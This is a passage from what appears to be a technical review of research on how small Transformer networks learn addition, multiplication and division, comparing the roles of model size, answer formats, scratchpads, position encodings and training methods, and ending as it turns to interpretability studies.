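Model size makes no difference in the last column, although the plain column alone could suggest that addition requires a very large model. Ada scored low in the other formats, but it might have learned them with more training, since each model went through its 1,000 examples only four times.

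Size mattered more for subtraction. With detailed scratchpads, Ada scored 81.5%, Curie 92.5% and Davinci 99.5%. Reversing the answers made all three models worse at subtraction, with Davinci's score falling from 84.8% to 66.0%. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model already trained on a lot of ordinary arithmetic first has to unlearn the usual order. So a format that helps a network trained from scratch may hinder one that has trained on general text.

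### The order in which a network learns the digits

Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, later trained the same kind of network, a 10.6-million-parameter NanoGPT, to add four numbers of up to three digits and measured its errors on each digit separately. It learned the thousands digit first and the units digit last, in both the plain and the reversed format. Its early wrong answers were already close to the right number, as if it were gradually refining an estimate. These results cast doubt on the simplest explanation for the success of reversed answers, that the format teaches column addition, because a network learning column addition should master the units first and then move left.

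Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the simple correlations a network can pick up. In a sum of random numbers, the units digit of one number doesn't help predict the units digit of the answer, because the other digits make every result equally likely. But a high leading digit makes a high total more likely. The network can learn this correlation early, which then lets it detect others. For example, if one of two digits in a column is a 7 and the column produces no carry, the other digit is at most 2, so the column gives 7, 8 or 9 before any incoming carry.

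To test this, the researchers replaced the thousands digit in the reversed training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. The network then never learned any of the lower digits, and its error rate on them stayed near 90%, the same as guessing. The same happened when they kept the correct answers but gave the network no training signal for the thousands digit.

In these experiments, the network learned plain sums faster than reversed ones, the opposite of what Lee and colleagues had found. Zhao and colleagues used four numbers instead of two, random sums instead of balanced ones, and a million examples instead of a few thousand, which may explain the difference. Reversing the answer therefore doesn't always help, even for networks of the same size and design.

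Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with networks of about 20 million and 100 million parameters, and fine-tuned Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, on the same task. All of them learned the high digits first. These results give no sign that larger networks switch to the method taught in school, though the comparison did not test how small a network can be and still learn to add. Changing how the network encodes position had a bigger effect. With either of two common alternatives, the 10-million-parameter network failed to learn the units digit of reversed answers even after two million training steps.

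Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models*, had models of several sizes add ten-digit numbers, starting from either the highest or the lowest digit. The order made almost no difference to models that were already nearly perfect, but weaker models did much better when they started from the lowest digit. This suggests that a convenient format can partly make up for a weaker model.

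Zhang and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. If a model's probabilities were exactly right, it would produce the same answers whatever order it wrote the digits in. With an imperfect model, an early mistake can affect every later digit, so it is safer to begin with the digits that are easiest to get right. They measure ease by how uncertain each digit is. For addition, this must mean the model's own uncertainty, because the two input numbers fully determine the answer.

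They also tested LLaDA, a general language model with eight billion parameters that can fill in the positions of its answer in any order. In one setting, with the same parameters each time, it correctly answered 84% of ten-digit sums when it filled in the answer from left to right, 92% from right to left, and 99% when it always filled in the positions it was most confident about.

### How far purpose-made data can replace size

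On three-digit addition, good data made up for a large difference in size. GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters got 8.4% of such sums right after general training, while a network less than a thousandth of its size was nearly perfect after about 4,000 reversed examples. The network's design can also help. In *Making Transformers Logical*, Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) trained Transformers on 4,000 random three-digit sums, or 0.4% of all such sums. A standard Transformer got 1% of the remaining sums right. Adding an adjustable mask that steered attention towards matching digits raised the average to 60%, though accuracy varied widely between runs.

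Lee and colleagues' reversed network did far better with a similar number of examples, but its task was easier because it wrote one digit at a time and could use the earlier digits to work out the carry. Ma and colleagues' networks had to produce the whole answer at once. The number of examples a network needs therefore depends on the format, the network's design and how it writes its answer.

Purpose-made data can only partly make up for a model's small size. Even with more examples and better formats, NanoGPT could not add numbers of lengths it had not seen in training. With scratchpads, Ada matched Davinci on addition but not on subtraction. According to the 2023 version of Lee and colleagues' paper, Nye and colleagues got models to handle longer numbers than they had trained on, but only models with more than 100 million parameters.

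General text also lacks most of what made the small networks succeed, such as balanced carries and a marker at each end of a sum. Lee and colleagues' mixture of arithmetic and Shakespeare comes closest to ordinary training, but sums and their scratchpads still made up about 46% of its tokens. This was also the setting where they found that the larger network had an advantage, perhaps partly because it had more parameters to share between Shakespeare and arithmetic.

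The fine-tuned GPT-3 models had both kinds of training. Ada could not add three-digit numbers after training on 300 billion tokens of general text, but it learned to do so from a thousand worked examples. Ada therefore had enough parameters to add such numbers even before fine-tuning. The result does not show how many sums a model of that size would have to meet in ordinary text to learn addition without fine-tuning. To find out, researchers would have to train models of several sizes on the same web text while varying how many sums it contains and how they are written.

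## Controlled training on multiplication and division

Multiplication was much harder than addition for Lee and colleagues' 10.6-million-parameter network, which learned three-digit addition almost perfectly but scored 4.6% on multiplying numbers of up to two digits.

### Multiplying 78 by 69

In the units column, 8 × 9 = 72, so one writes 2 and carries 7. The tens column has two products, 8 × 6 = 48 and 7 × 9 = 63. With the carry they total 118, so one writes 8 and carries 11. In the hundreds column, 7 × 6 = 42, and the carry raises this to 53, so one writes 3 and carries 5. The answer is 78 × 69 = 5382.

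Computing the tens digit of 78 + 69 takes one small addition and a carry of 0 or 1, while computing the tens digit of 78 × 69 takes three multiplications, and the carry into that column can be anything from 0 to 8.

Writing the lowest digit first helps less in multiplication than in addition. Suppose a network has written 2, 8 and 3 and needs the leading digit. The 3 shows that the hundreds column, 42 plus the carry from the tens column, ended in 3. But that carry could have been 1, which would make the leading digit 4, or 11, which would make it 5. To choose, the network has to recompute the total of the tens column or have it stored.

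Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, measured how much these overlapping products matter. They trained one-layer Transformers to multiply five-digit numbers, with some digits of the second factor fixed at zero. With the answer's lowest digit first, accuracy was 99.3% when only the units digit of the second factor varied and 8.1% when the tens digit varied too. Accuracy was 22% when the two varying digits were at opposite ends of the factor, as in 40007, which makes the products larger but means they overlap in fewer columns. When all five digits varied, the network got no answers right. It nearly always got the first and last digits right, but was no better than guessing on most of the middle ones.

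### Direct training and larger networks

In direct training, a network is given problems and answers but no intermediate steps. Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer network with four attention heads this way, from scratch, on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. It got 81% of the digits right but only about 1% of the answers. If each of the eight digits had the same independent chance of being right, it would have gotten about 19% of the answers right (0.81⁸). The actual share was much lower because the errors kept falling on the same middle digits. The network learned the two lowest digits and the highest one early, then the third-lowest, and never mastered the other four.

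Training for 60 passes through the data instead of 13 made no difference, and a larger network with 12 layers and eight heads also scored about 1%. Bai and colleagues conclude that scaling doesn't help, but they gave the larger network no more data. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, trained another 12-layer model directly on ten times as many four-digit products, and it scored 29%. Their model, GPT-2 Small, had 117 million parameters and had already been trained on general text, which may also have helped. It scored only 1% on five-digit products.

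Accuracy did rise with size in the MathGLM family of arithmetic models, whose published scores Deng and colleagues use for comparison. Without writing out steps, the model with 100 million parameters got 56% of five-digit products right, the one with 500 million got 60%, and the one with two billion got 90%.

Qiu and colleagues tested three changes, separately and together, on five-digit products. They added layers, reversed the answer's digits, and included more easy examples, in which the second factor had at most one nonzero digit.

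| Changes to the one-layer network | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Reversed answer only | 0 |
| More easy examples only | 0 |
| More layers only | 1.6 |
| More layers and reversed answer | 8.7 |
| More layers and more easy examples | 64.9 |
| All three | 99.9 |

These networks needed extra layers to succeed, but extra layers alone achieved almost nothing. In a separate comparison of depths, which seems to include the additional easy examples, a four-layer network scored 97.4% with reversed answers, while a 12-layer one scored 79.1% with plain answers. Reversing the answers therefore helped the four-layer network more than adding eight layers did. Training lasted only 2,000 steps, so some of the low scores might have risen with more training.

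### Removing the written steps gradually

Deng and colleagues developed a way to train a model on written steps so that it can eventually answer without writing them. To multiply 12 by 34, GPT-2 Small first learns to write 48 + 360 before the answer, with the digits of each number reversed. The researchers then remove the first token of the steps from the training examples, later the next one, and so on until only the problem and the answer remain. At each stage, the model has to do a little more of the calculation internally.

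These are the percentages of correct answers from GPT-2 Small:

| Digits in each factor | Direct training | Steps removed gradually | Steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 1 | 95 | 100 |
| 7 | 0 | 95 | 100 |
| 9 | 0 | 99 | 100 |

The models in the second and third columns have the same number of parameters and generate the same number of tokens, so only their training can explain the gap. GPT-2 Small trained with gradual removal also outperformed the MathGLM model with two billion parameters on five-digit multiplication.

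Each deletion changes what the model has to predict, which can destabilise training. Deng and colleagues therefore reset the optimiser, the program that adjusts the parameters, after each deletion. They also occasionally removed a few extra tokens ahead of schedule. On seven-digit products, leaving out either measure or removing tokens twice as fast lowered accuracy.

An earlier method had made the same task seem to require a larger model. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), Deng, Shieber and others trained one model to reproduce the internal states of another that wrote out its steps. On five-digit multiplication, this raised the accuracy of the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium from 2% to 96%, but the 12-layer GPT-2 Small reached only 10%. Six months later, gradual removal brought GPT-2 Small to 95%.

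Even when the steps were removed gradually, GPT-2 Small could not learn to multiply 11-digit numbers without any of them, though it scored over 70% with some still written out. Deng and colleagues attribute this limit to the model's capacity. But the 2023 result is a reason for caution, since a better training schedule might raise this limit too.

### What the directly trained network failed to learn

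Bai and colleagues used gradual removal to train their two-layer network, again from scratch and on the same 80,800 problems. The network scored 100%, compared with about 1% after direct training. They report that this was the smallest architecture for which the method worked.

To see what the directly trained network was missing, the researchers changed one input digit at a time and measured the effect on each predicted answer digit. In the successful network, the middle digits of the answer responded to all the input digits they depend on, while in the directly trained one they responded to only some of them. A simple linear formula could also recover each column's running total (118 in the tens column of 78 × 69) from the internal vectors much more accurately in the successful network. That network's first layer combined pairs of digits and stored information about their products at various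 positions, and its second layer collected the products needed for the next digit.

Bai and colleagues conclude that direct training gets stuck in a local optimum, a set of parameters that no small change improves even though much better ones exist. If so, the network might need only a push towards the right intermediate values. They attached small linear outputs to two attention heads and trained these to predict the running totals, using

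total loss = per-token loss + λ × squared error in the running totals

where λ sets the weight of the extra term. The two-layer network then scored 99% without ever seeing written steps. It learned the outer digits first and worked inwards. Zhao and colleagues observed a similar order when a network learned to multiply long numbers by a single digit.

The extra loss term works only because someone already knows which intermediate value matters, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that it is specific to this task. Qiu and colleagues' networks learned longer products with no extra loss term and no written steps, so Bai and colleagues overgeneralize when they claim that ordinary next-token training doesn't encourage Transformers to learn such long-range links.

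### A space between the digits

An even smaller change, separating the digits with spaces, can be enough for a small network to learn multiplication. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a six-layer network with 4.8 million parameters (not counting its token table) on a million products of four-digit numbers. The network wrote the answers directly, highest digit first. It got 1% of the products right when the digits ran together, as in 0123, and 89% when a space token separated them, as in 0 1 2 3.

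The researchers repeated the run with spaces using two other random seeds and got 80% and 78%. They ran the version without spaces only once, but its middle digits had not converged even after twice as many training steps.

Satariyan and colleagues suggest that spaces help by giving the network a free position for each prediction. Without spaces, the vector at a digit's position has to represent that digit and also prepare the next one. With spaces, the network predicts each digit from the space before it, where the vector doesn't also have to represent a digit. But spaces also nearly double the number of positions at which the network can compute, and they may make the columns easier to align. The researchers list these alternative explanations as still to be tested.

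The researchers also looked at how the network represents carries, which reached 30 in their data. When they plotted the vectors at the space before the thousands digit, the points formed a ring, and the angle around the ring corresponded to the carry into the thousands column. By the last layer, the points had regrouped according to the digit the network was about to write.

A pattern like this could be a by-product that the network never uses. To check, the researchers took problems with a carry of 10 into the thousands column and replaced the vector at that space with one from a problem with a carry of 5. They chose pairs of problems in which the products in that column had the same or nearly the same total. The network wrote the digit implied by the new carry in 46% of cases when they made the swap after the third of the six layers, and in 84% when they made it after the fifth.

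The network therefore uses this information, although the vector might hold the column's whole total instead of the carry alone. The test can't tell these possibilities apart, because the products in the matched problems have the same total. For the next two columns to the left, the carry first appeared at a neighbouring space, so the network doesn't handle every column the same way. Its remaining errors were almost always off by one, as one would expect from a slightly wrong angle.

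### Long division

Long division starts with the highest digit, and each step depends on the remainder from the one before. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer network to divide eight-digit numbers by three-digit ones, and it got 1.2% of the quotients right. Accuracy by digit fell from 98.7% on the highest digit of the quotient to 10.5% on the fifth, then rose to 90.5% on the last. The last digit is easier because these divisions leave no remainder. If the dividend ends in 4 and the divisor in 6, for example, the quotient must end in 4 or 9.

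Adding layers raised division accuracy to 65.1%. Also reversing the answer's digits, which helps with multiplication, lowered it to 30.1%, because the network then had to begin with the digits that long division produces last. With written steps and more layers, the network scored 100%.

*Teaching Autoregressive Language Models Complex Tasks By Demonstration* (2021) had already shown that written steps can help with division. After training on 200 worked examples, a model with prior language training solved most of a set of remainder problems. In earlier work by others, a model with 30 million parameters had scored just under 40% on such problems after two million training examples, and one with 400 million about 60%.

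In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Kasliwal (2026) trained six-layer networks with about 10.6 million parameters (49.3 million with the token tables) on all four arithmetic operations, using scratchpads. Kasliwal reports that a staged curriculum and a new scratchpad raised division accuracy from 4% to 60%. The curriculum began with addition and subtraction, moved to single-digit multiplication and then longer products, and ended with a mixture that was 45% division.

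The standard network's score rose from 4% to 56%. The 60% score came from a different design, which chooses between several feed-forward blocks for each token, and a comparable run of that design had already scored 20%. Each score is based on only 25 problems.

The new scratchpad probably contributed more than the curriculum, since the network that scored 4% had also followed a curriculum but used the old scratchpad. The old scratchpad required the network to guess large multiples of the divisor, whereas with the new one it finds the quotient digit by digit. For 3024 ÷ 6, it takes 30, writes 5, brings down the 2, writes 0, brings down the 4 and writes 4. Kasliwal did not try the new scratchpad without a curriculum, so the size of each effect is unknown.

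On a larger test of 1,000 divisions, the standard network got 86.7% right when the divisor had one digit and 9.4% when it had two. After another 20,000 training steps, its accuracy on one-digit divisors had dropped to zero. Training had reached the end of the file and started again with addition and subtraction, and the network lost its ability to divide. Kasliwal attributes the loss to the small network's lack of spare parameters, but did not test whether a much larger network would have kept the ability.

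Multiplication accuracy was low throughout, reaching at most 11.2% on the larger test. For 983 × 43, the network calculated all six partial products correctly but added them up to 43,992 instead of 42,269. Kasliwal argues that adding up to nine numbers at once is too much for six layers and suggests adding them in pairs, but has not tried it. The test procedure may also have lowered accuracy, because it drew each token at random according to the network's probabilities instead of taking the most probable one, which gives even a good network many chances to make an error in a long scratchpad.

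### Whether language training has to come first

Kasliwal also concludes that a network must train on ordinary language before it can learn arithmetic. The networks trained first on Wikipedia articles and then for 5,000 steps on arithmetic. With only 10 steps of Wikipedia training, none scored above 2% across the four operations. With 20,000 steps of it, the two most modern designs scored 33% and 36%.

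Lee and colleagues found the opposite for addition, since their networks started from random parameters and became almost perfect. Kasliwal describes those networks as having had language training, but the main experiments had none. The two set-ups differ in several ways:

| | Lee and colleagues | Kasliwal |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Usually one operation | Four operations together |
| Possible tokens | 13 for plain sums | 50,257 |
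| Numbers | One token per digit | Often several digits per token |
| Output | The answer, with or without steps | Steps between special tags, then the answer |

A network without language training therefore has much more to learn in Kasliwal's set-up before it can do any arithmetic. Kasliwal's inspection supports this, since the failing networks never learned to produce the opening and closing tags properly. They failed to learn the format, so the result doesn't show whether they could have learned to calculate.

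The networks without language training also had little time to learn arithmetic. Even with 20,000 steps of Wikipedia text, the standard network got only 56% of additions right after 5,000 steps of arithmetic, but it got all of them right after 100,000. Kasliwal did not give the networks without language training this longer run. In a related experiment, padding filled most of each training block, so the networks learned from less than a fifth as many arithmetic tokens, and accuracy fell from 40% to 1%.

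Language training can still help a network learn arithmetic. Nogueira and colleagues trained models on 1,000 additions in unusual number systems such as base 19, and prior language training helped even though the models are very unlikely to have seen such sums before. But Bai and colleagues and Satariyan and colleagues also trained their multiplication networks from scratch, so language training isn't a general prerequisite. Kasliwal's result applies to one format and a short training run, with a single random seed.

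### Capacity, sequential steps and training signal

For products of four to nine digits, a lack of parameters is not the main obstacle. With no change in size, Bai and colleagues' two-layer network went from about 1% to 100% accuracy, and GPT-2 Small went from 0% to 99% on nine-digit products. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* also concludes from earlier successes at fixed lengths that Transformers have enough capacity. Still, larger MathGLM models did better, and a network with spare parameters may need fewer helpful examples or a less careful training schedule.

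Very shallow networks are limited by how many sequential steps they can compute. Having a network write out its steps tests this limit separately from size, because it adds computation without adding parameters, whereas an extra layer adds both. In Qiu and colleagues' 2026 experiments, a one-layer network that scored zero on five-digit products scored 80.2% when it wrote out steps and 99.6% when it also reversed the answer, so it had enough parameters to multiply but had been computing too few steps. This agrees with the theorems on fixed-depth Transformers, which show that written steps can make up for missing layers. But too few steps can't explain why Bai and colleagues' directly trained networks failed, since two layers were enough with better training and networks without it failed even with 12 layers.

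The remaining factor is the training signal, which is what the examples and the loss teach the network about the intermediate steps. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 networks from scratch to multiply four-, five- and seven-digit numbers, changing only the share of examples that included written steps. The networks learned quickly when every example included them, but when only 10% or 25% did, accuracy stayed close to zero as long as the program always picked the most probable token.

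Some of these networks had nevertheless learned to multiply. When the program drew tokens at random according to their predicted probabilities, accuracy in some runs jumped to roughly the share of training examples that included steps. The networks wrote out steps about that often and were right when they did, but otherwise they guessed. Because guessing was more common, the ability never appeared when the program always took the most probable token.

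Tsilivis and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which a network generates its own answers and training favours the correct ones. Accuracy soon rose, in some cases from about zero to 100%. The method failed on seven-digit products when only 10% of the examples included steps, because those networks had not learned the procedure. In the successful runs, a network went from seemingly unable to multiply to almost perfect without growing in size, an improvement much like those that surveys of language models attribute to scale. Worked multiplications are presumably rarer in general text than in any of these training sets, so a language model that scores low on direct answers could also have learned a procedure that it seldom uses.

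## Tests on numbers longer than those in training

Researchers usually test small Transformers on numbers no longer than those in the training data. A network can get every ten-digit sum right and still fail with eleven digits, as Lee and colleagues' network did when going from seven digits to eight. It can't have memorised all the ten-digit answers, so it must have learned some method, but people usually take knowing how to add to mean having a method that works at any length. If adding parameters fixed the failure, that would be good evidence that learning addition properly takes a large model.

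### How absolute position codes fail

Lee and colleagues' network used an absolute position code, a separate learned vector for each place in the text. Suppose such a network trains only on two-digit sums and then gets a three-digit one:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 4 | 7 | + | 3 | 8 | = | | |
| Test | 1 | 4 | 7 | + | 2 | 3 | 8 | = |

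In training, the units digits are always at positions 2 and 5. In the test sum, those positions hold a tens digit and a hundreds digit, so the network adds 4 and 2. The test sum has 11 tokens, including its answer. Training sums have at most 9, so the codes for positions 10 and 11 still have their random starting values.

Padding numbers keeps each column in the same position, but a network can still fail on numbers longer than those in training. In *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2024) trained networks on padded numbers of up to five digits. Accuracy dropped sharply at six digits because no training example had a digit in the sixth column.

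The researchers then added zeros to the right of the training numbers, which put digits in the higher columns too. The network got over 99.9% of these shifted sums right but still failed on numbers that were longer without the added zeros. Most of its errors on ten-digit sums were in the units digit, apparently because it had learned to associate digits far to the left with zeros on the right. A relative code, which gives attention only the distance between two tokens, worked much better. Networks with this code generalized from five digits to nearly 50, with a gradual loss of accuracy.

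### Labels and codes for matching digits

In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) divide addition into two steps, finding the right digits and adding them with the carry. They consider the first step harder because the second has only a limited number of cases. When networks trained on up to ten digits got 11-digit sums wrong, they had often used digits next to the correct ones. Bie and colleagues found similar misalignments in the leading models of 2025.

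Index hints, which another group introduced in 2023, put a label before each digit. For example, 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1. To write the digit after b in the answer, the network finds the earlier b's and reads the digits that follow them. During training, the labels are a random run of consecutive symbols from a list of 102, so the network is trained on all of them. Zhou and colleagues combined the hints with reversed numbers and a relative position code called FIRE.

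Hints roughly double the length of the text. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) puts the same information into the position code instead. Its "Abacus" embeddings encode each digit's place, counted from the start of its own number. The numbers are written in reverse, so all units digits share one code, all tens digits share another, and so on, however long the numbers are.

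The network can't use the code for the hundredth digit unless that code was trained. In training, the count therefore starts at a random value between 1 and 100, so the digits of a three-digit number might get the codes 58, 59 and 60. This trains the high codes without using long numbers. In tests, the count starts at 1.

Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, independently developed almost the same method. They pad the numbers with zeros, reverse only the answer and give matching digits the same position number. Here is 653 + 49 = 702, with a random starting value of 6:

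| Token | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position number | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

These are the main results for adding two numbers:

| Method | Parameters | Longest training numbers | Longest test numbers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index hints and FIRE | 25 million | 40 digits | 100 digits | Over 98% in the best of ten runs |
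| Abacus, 16 separate layers | 122 million | 20 digits | 100 digits | 92.9% on average over longer sums |
| Abacus, eight layers used twice | 64 million | 20 digits | 100 digits | About 99% on average over longer sums |
| Position coupling, one layer | About 4 million, judging by its dimensions | 30 digits | 200 digits | Median above 95% |

The accuracies are not strictly comparable. Zhou and colleagues report their best run, and other random seeds did far worse. Cho and colleagues report medians, but in each run they tested the saved copy of the network with the lowest loss on 200-digit sums. The network never trained on such sums.

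### Size compared with position codes

Zhou and colleagues also trained networks with 2, 5 and 268 million parameters. The 5-million-parameter network got 80% of 100-digit sums right, more than the 268-million-parameter one. The smallest network became less accurate as the numbers got longer, so 2 million parameters may be too few for this method. Results varied too much between runs to be sure which of the two larger networks is better, but the fiftyfold increase in size didn't reliably improve accuracy.

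Training on longer numbers helped much more. Networks trained on numbers of up to 20 digits could handle 25 digits, those trained on up to 30 could handle 45, and those trained on up to 40 could handle 100. Without index hints, none of the position codes that Zhou and colleagues tried worked well on numbers longer than those in training.

McLeish and colleagues kept the number of layer passes at 16 but varied the number of distinct layers, from 16 separate layers (122 million parameters) to one layer used 16 times (12 million). The best network used eight layers twice, and made half as many errors on longer sums as a comparable network with 16 separate layers and about twice as many parameters. Networks with only eight passes did worse, so the amount of computation mattered even though extra parameters did not help. Abacus embeddings did better than FIRE or no position code in all of these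 designs.

The remaining limit on length came mostly from the range of codes the network had trained. Five networks trained on 20-digit numbers scored at least 95% on 120-digit numbers, which was about as far as their codes went. Networks trained on 30-digit numbers with a wider range of starting values could add numbers of around 200 digits.

In Cho and colleagues' experiments, networks with one to five layers (roughly 10 to 50 million parameters) did about equally well, and one with six layers did slightly worse. Without coupled positions, a one-layer network struggled to learn even the training sums. This is partly because, as Cho and colleagues prove, a one-layer Transformer with no position code must begin its answers to 123 + 456 and 321 + 654 with the same digit, since the two problems contain the same tokens. Such a network could get at most 6.2% of three-digit sums right.

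With coupled positions, they prove that suitable parameters exist for a network with one layer and two attention heads to add numbers of up to

2^⌊(d − 17)/2⌋ − 2 digits

where d is the length of its vectors and the brackets mean rounding down. A length of 37 is enough for 1,022 digits. The size a network needs therefore depends heavily on what its position code already provides.

When Cho and colleagues left out the zeros and the reversal, however, a six-layer network did better than a one-layer one. They suggest that this format requires a more complicated method, which a larger network can learn more easily.

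### More than two numbers, and multiplication

*Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to longer lists of numbers. The network starts from 0 and writes a running total after each number, with the total's digits reversed. For 57 + 48 + 96, the totals are 0, 57, 105 and 201 before reversal. Each digit has two position codes, one for its place within its number and one for that number's place in the list.

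Researchers trained a six-layer network with 63 million parameters on lists of up to ten numbers with up to ten digits each. They then tested it on every combination of list length and digit count up to 30 numbers of 30 digits, and its median accuracy was at least 67.8% on each. A network with two layers and two attention heads per layer did better, with at least 90%. The longest problems require 1,023 correct tokens in a row, so 90% accuracy on them means roughly one error per 10,000 tokens.

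Performance showed no overall trend across 12 combinations of depth and number of heads. The worst network, with one layer and two heads, could add more numbers than in training but failed when the numbers themselves were longer. This method therefore requires some minimum size, but it is very low. Networks without written totals scored close to zero outside the training range, whichever position code they used.

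To multiply two numbers, the network first writes the product of one number and each digit of the other, then adds these products one by one. After training on factors of up to ten digits, the 63-million-parameter network achieved a median accuracy of at least 78.55% when multiplying numbers of up to 20 digits by numbers of up to 15 digits.

Multiplication without written steps remains harder to extend to longer numbers. McLeish and colleagues trained a 34-million-parameter network, which used its four layers four times, on factors of up to 15 digits. It was nearly perfect within that range but did poorly on longer factors. Depth also mattered in a 2024 study by Cho and colleagues, in which models multiplied long numbers by two-digit ones. Models with one layer failed even on the training lengths, while those with two or more could handle longer numbers.

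### A tiny network and thousand-digit sums

*Arbitrary-Length Generalization for Addition in a Tiny Transformer* (Patriota, 2024) describes a two-layer network trained on sums of one- and two-digit numbers. Judging by its dimensions, the network has only about 100,000 parameters. The paper reports a perfect score on more than a thousand sums of numbers with up to 1,000 digits, and correct answers to some sums of 300,000-digit numbers.

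However, the network never receives a long number. To add 79 and 14, a program first gives it the digits 9 and 4, and it outputs 13. The program then gives it "13C71", which contains the previous output, a separator and the next two digits. The network adds 7, 1 and the carry and outputs 9. The program joins the last digits of the two outputs to make 93.

For a 1,000-digit sum, the program repeats this step 1,000 times. The previous answer can only be between 0 and 19, so there are about 2,000 possible inputs. Once the network has learned them all, the program can add numbers of any length.

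Patriota's network has learned to add two digits and a carry. An ordinary program finds the next column for it, so the claim about 1,000 digits applies to the network and the program together. Patriota argues that people also add large numbers a column at a time, which is true, but they have to find the next column themselves.

### Networks that reuse their layers

Another way to handle longer numbers is to run the network for more steps. A looped Transformer does this by applying the same layers repeatedly, which adds no parameters. *ALTA* (2024) presents a looped adder compiled from a hand-written program, without training. It needs two more passes than there are digits in the longer of the two numbers being added, and it got every test sum of up to 50 digits right.

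Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, trained looped Transformers without a position code and had them output the whole answer at once. Their method works only for tasks that a network can solve by repeating one step. In binary addition, for example, each pass can add the digits without carrying and work out the carries for the next pass. The training data give the number of passes for each sum but not the intermediate results. Fan and colleagues call the position codes designed for arithmetic tailor-made and not general, but their own networks also get a hint, the number of passes. According to *Position as Probability* (2025), accuracy falls to zero when the number of passes differs from the preset one.

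More recently, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, trained networks on binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and tested them on 20 to 60. Ordinary Transformers with three and 60 layers both failed soon after the training lengths, so twenty times as many layers did not solve the problem. Looping a block of three layers helped, but the benefit depended on the number of passes in training:

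| Passes in training | Average accuracy, 20 to 60 digits (%) | Longest numbers with at least 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 34.2 | 25 digits |
| One per digit | 22.1 | 20 digits |
| One per digit, randomly varied by up to 5 | 30.9 | 25 digits |
| Chosen by a learned rule | 45.0 | 30 digits |

The accuracies are averages over 32 runs, which often differed widely. They also count a sum as correct if at least one number of passes gives the right answer. When the learned rule set the number of passes, its average accuracy fell from 45.0% to 39.2%. Looped networks without a position code therefore generalize to longer numbers much less reliably than networks that receive each digit's place as input.

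### How much of addition the remedies build in

Index hints, Abacus embeddings and position coupling mark which digits belong together. Cho and colleagues say that they build the known structure of the task into the model. If aligning the digits is the harder part of addition, as Zhou and colleagues argue, supplying the alignment weakens the claim that the network learned to add by itself.

The network still has to learn the digit sums and the carrying from examples. Cho and colleagues examined a trained one-layer network with two attention heads and found that one head gathered the two digits of the current column, while the other gathered the two input digits and the answer digit of the previous column. Ganesan's five-parameter design also detects carries from those three digits, but Cho's network learned the method in training. The network can fairly be said to have learned column addition,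 although it was told which digits belonged to the same column.

A network needs some built-in assumption to add longer numbers, because short sums are consistent with more than one way of handling them. For example, a network that ignores every digit after the tenth fits ten-digit training data as well as one that adds correctly. Sabbaghi and colleagues conclude that the structure has to be built in explicitly. They prove that, in a simplified linear Transformer, a relative position code generalises to longer inputs but training on shifted data does not. Schoolchildren also get help with this structure, since teachers tell them to line up the digits.

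The remedies differ in how specific their assumptions are. A relative position code is useful for many kinds of text, while position coupling requires the designer to know in advance which tokens match. McLeish and colleagues showed that Abacus embeddings can be combined with general-purpose position codes, but they did not test the combination on ordinary language, so it is unclear how much the method would help a general language model.

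Training data can sometimes replace a special position encoding. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), networks trained only on addition with reversed digits failed on longer numbers. Networks also trained on related tasks with longer inputs could often add numbers as long as those inputs. This method builds in less knowledge of addition than a special encoding does, but the network does see long inputs during training.

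Even among random 200-digit sums, only about one in 1,100 has a carry that passes through five or more positions. Scores on long random sums, like those in AdderBoard, are therefore better evidence that a model can align digits than that it can carry.

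## Inspecting trained models: what small and large ones compute

Two networks can add equally well using different methods. If large language models relied on a method that small networks can't learn, size might matter even where the scores are equal. Researchers check for this by looking for the parts of a trained model that do the adding.

### Finding a part and changing it

Researchers can read and alter every value inside a network. They usually first look for a part whose activity varies with something of interest, such as the carry. The part may be an attention head or a neuron (a single unit of a feed-forward layer). They then change its output while the network solves a problem and check whether the answer changes as predicted. In ablation, they replace the output with zero or an average. In patching, they replace it with the same part's output from a different problem, as in the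 experiment that swapped carries inside a multiplication network. A set of parts that together perform a task is called a circuit.

Changing the part is essential because a network can hold information it never uses. Dalton points out that an earlier study could read carries from a language model's internal vectors but didn't show that the model used them.

### A one-layer adder and its blind spot

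Quirke and Barez (*Understanding Addition In Transformers*, 2023) studied a one-layer network with three attention heads that adds five-digit numbers and outputs the answer starting with the highest digit. Because there is only one layer, no position can use what the layer computed at another position, so the network has to work out each answer digit in one step.

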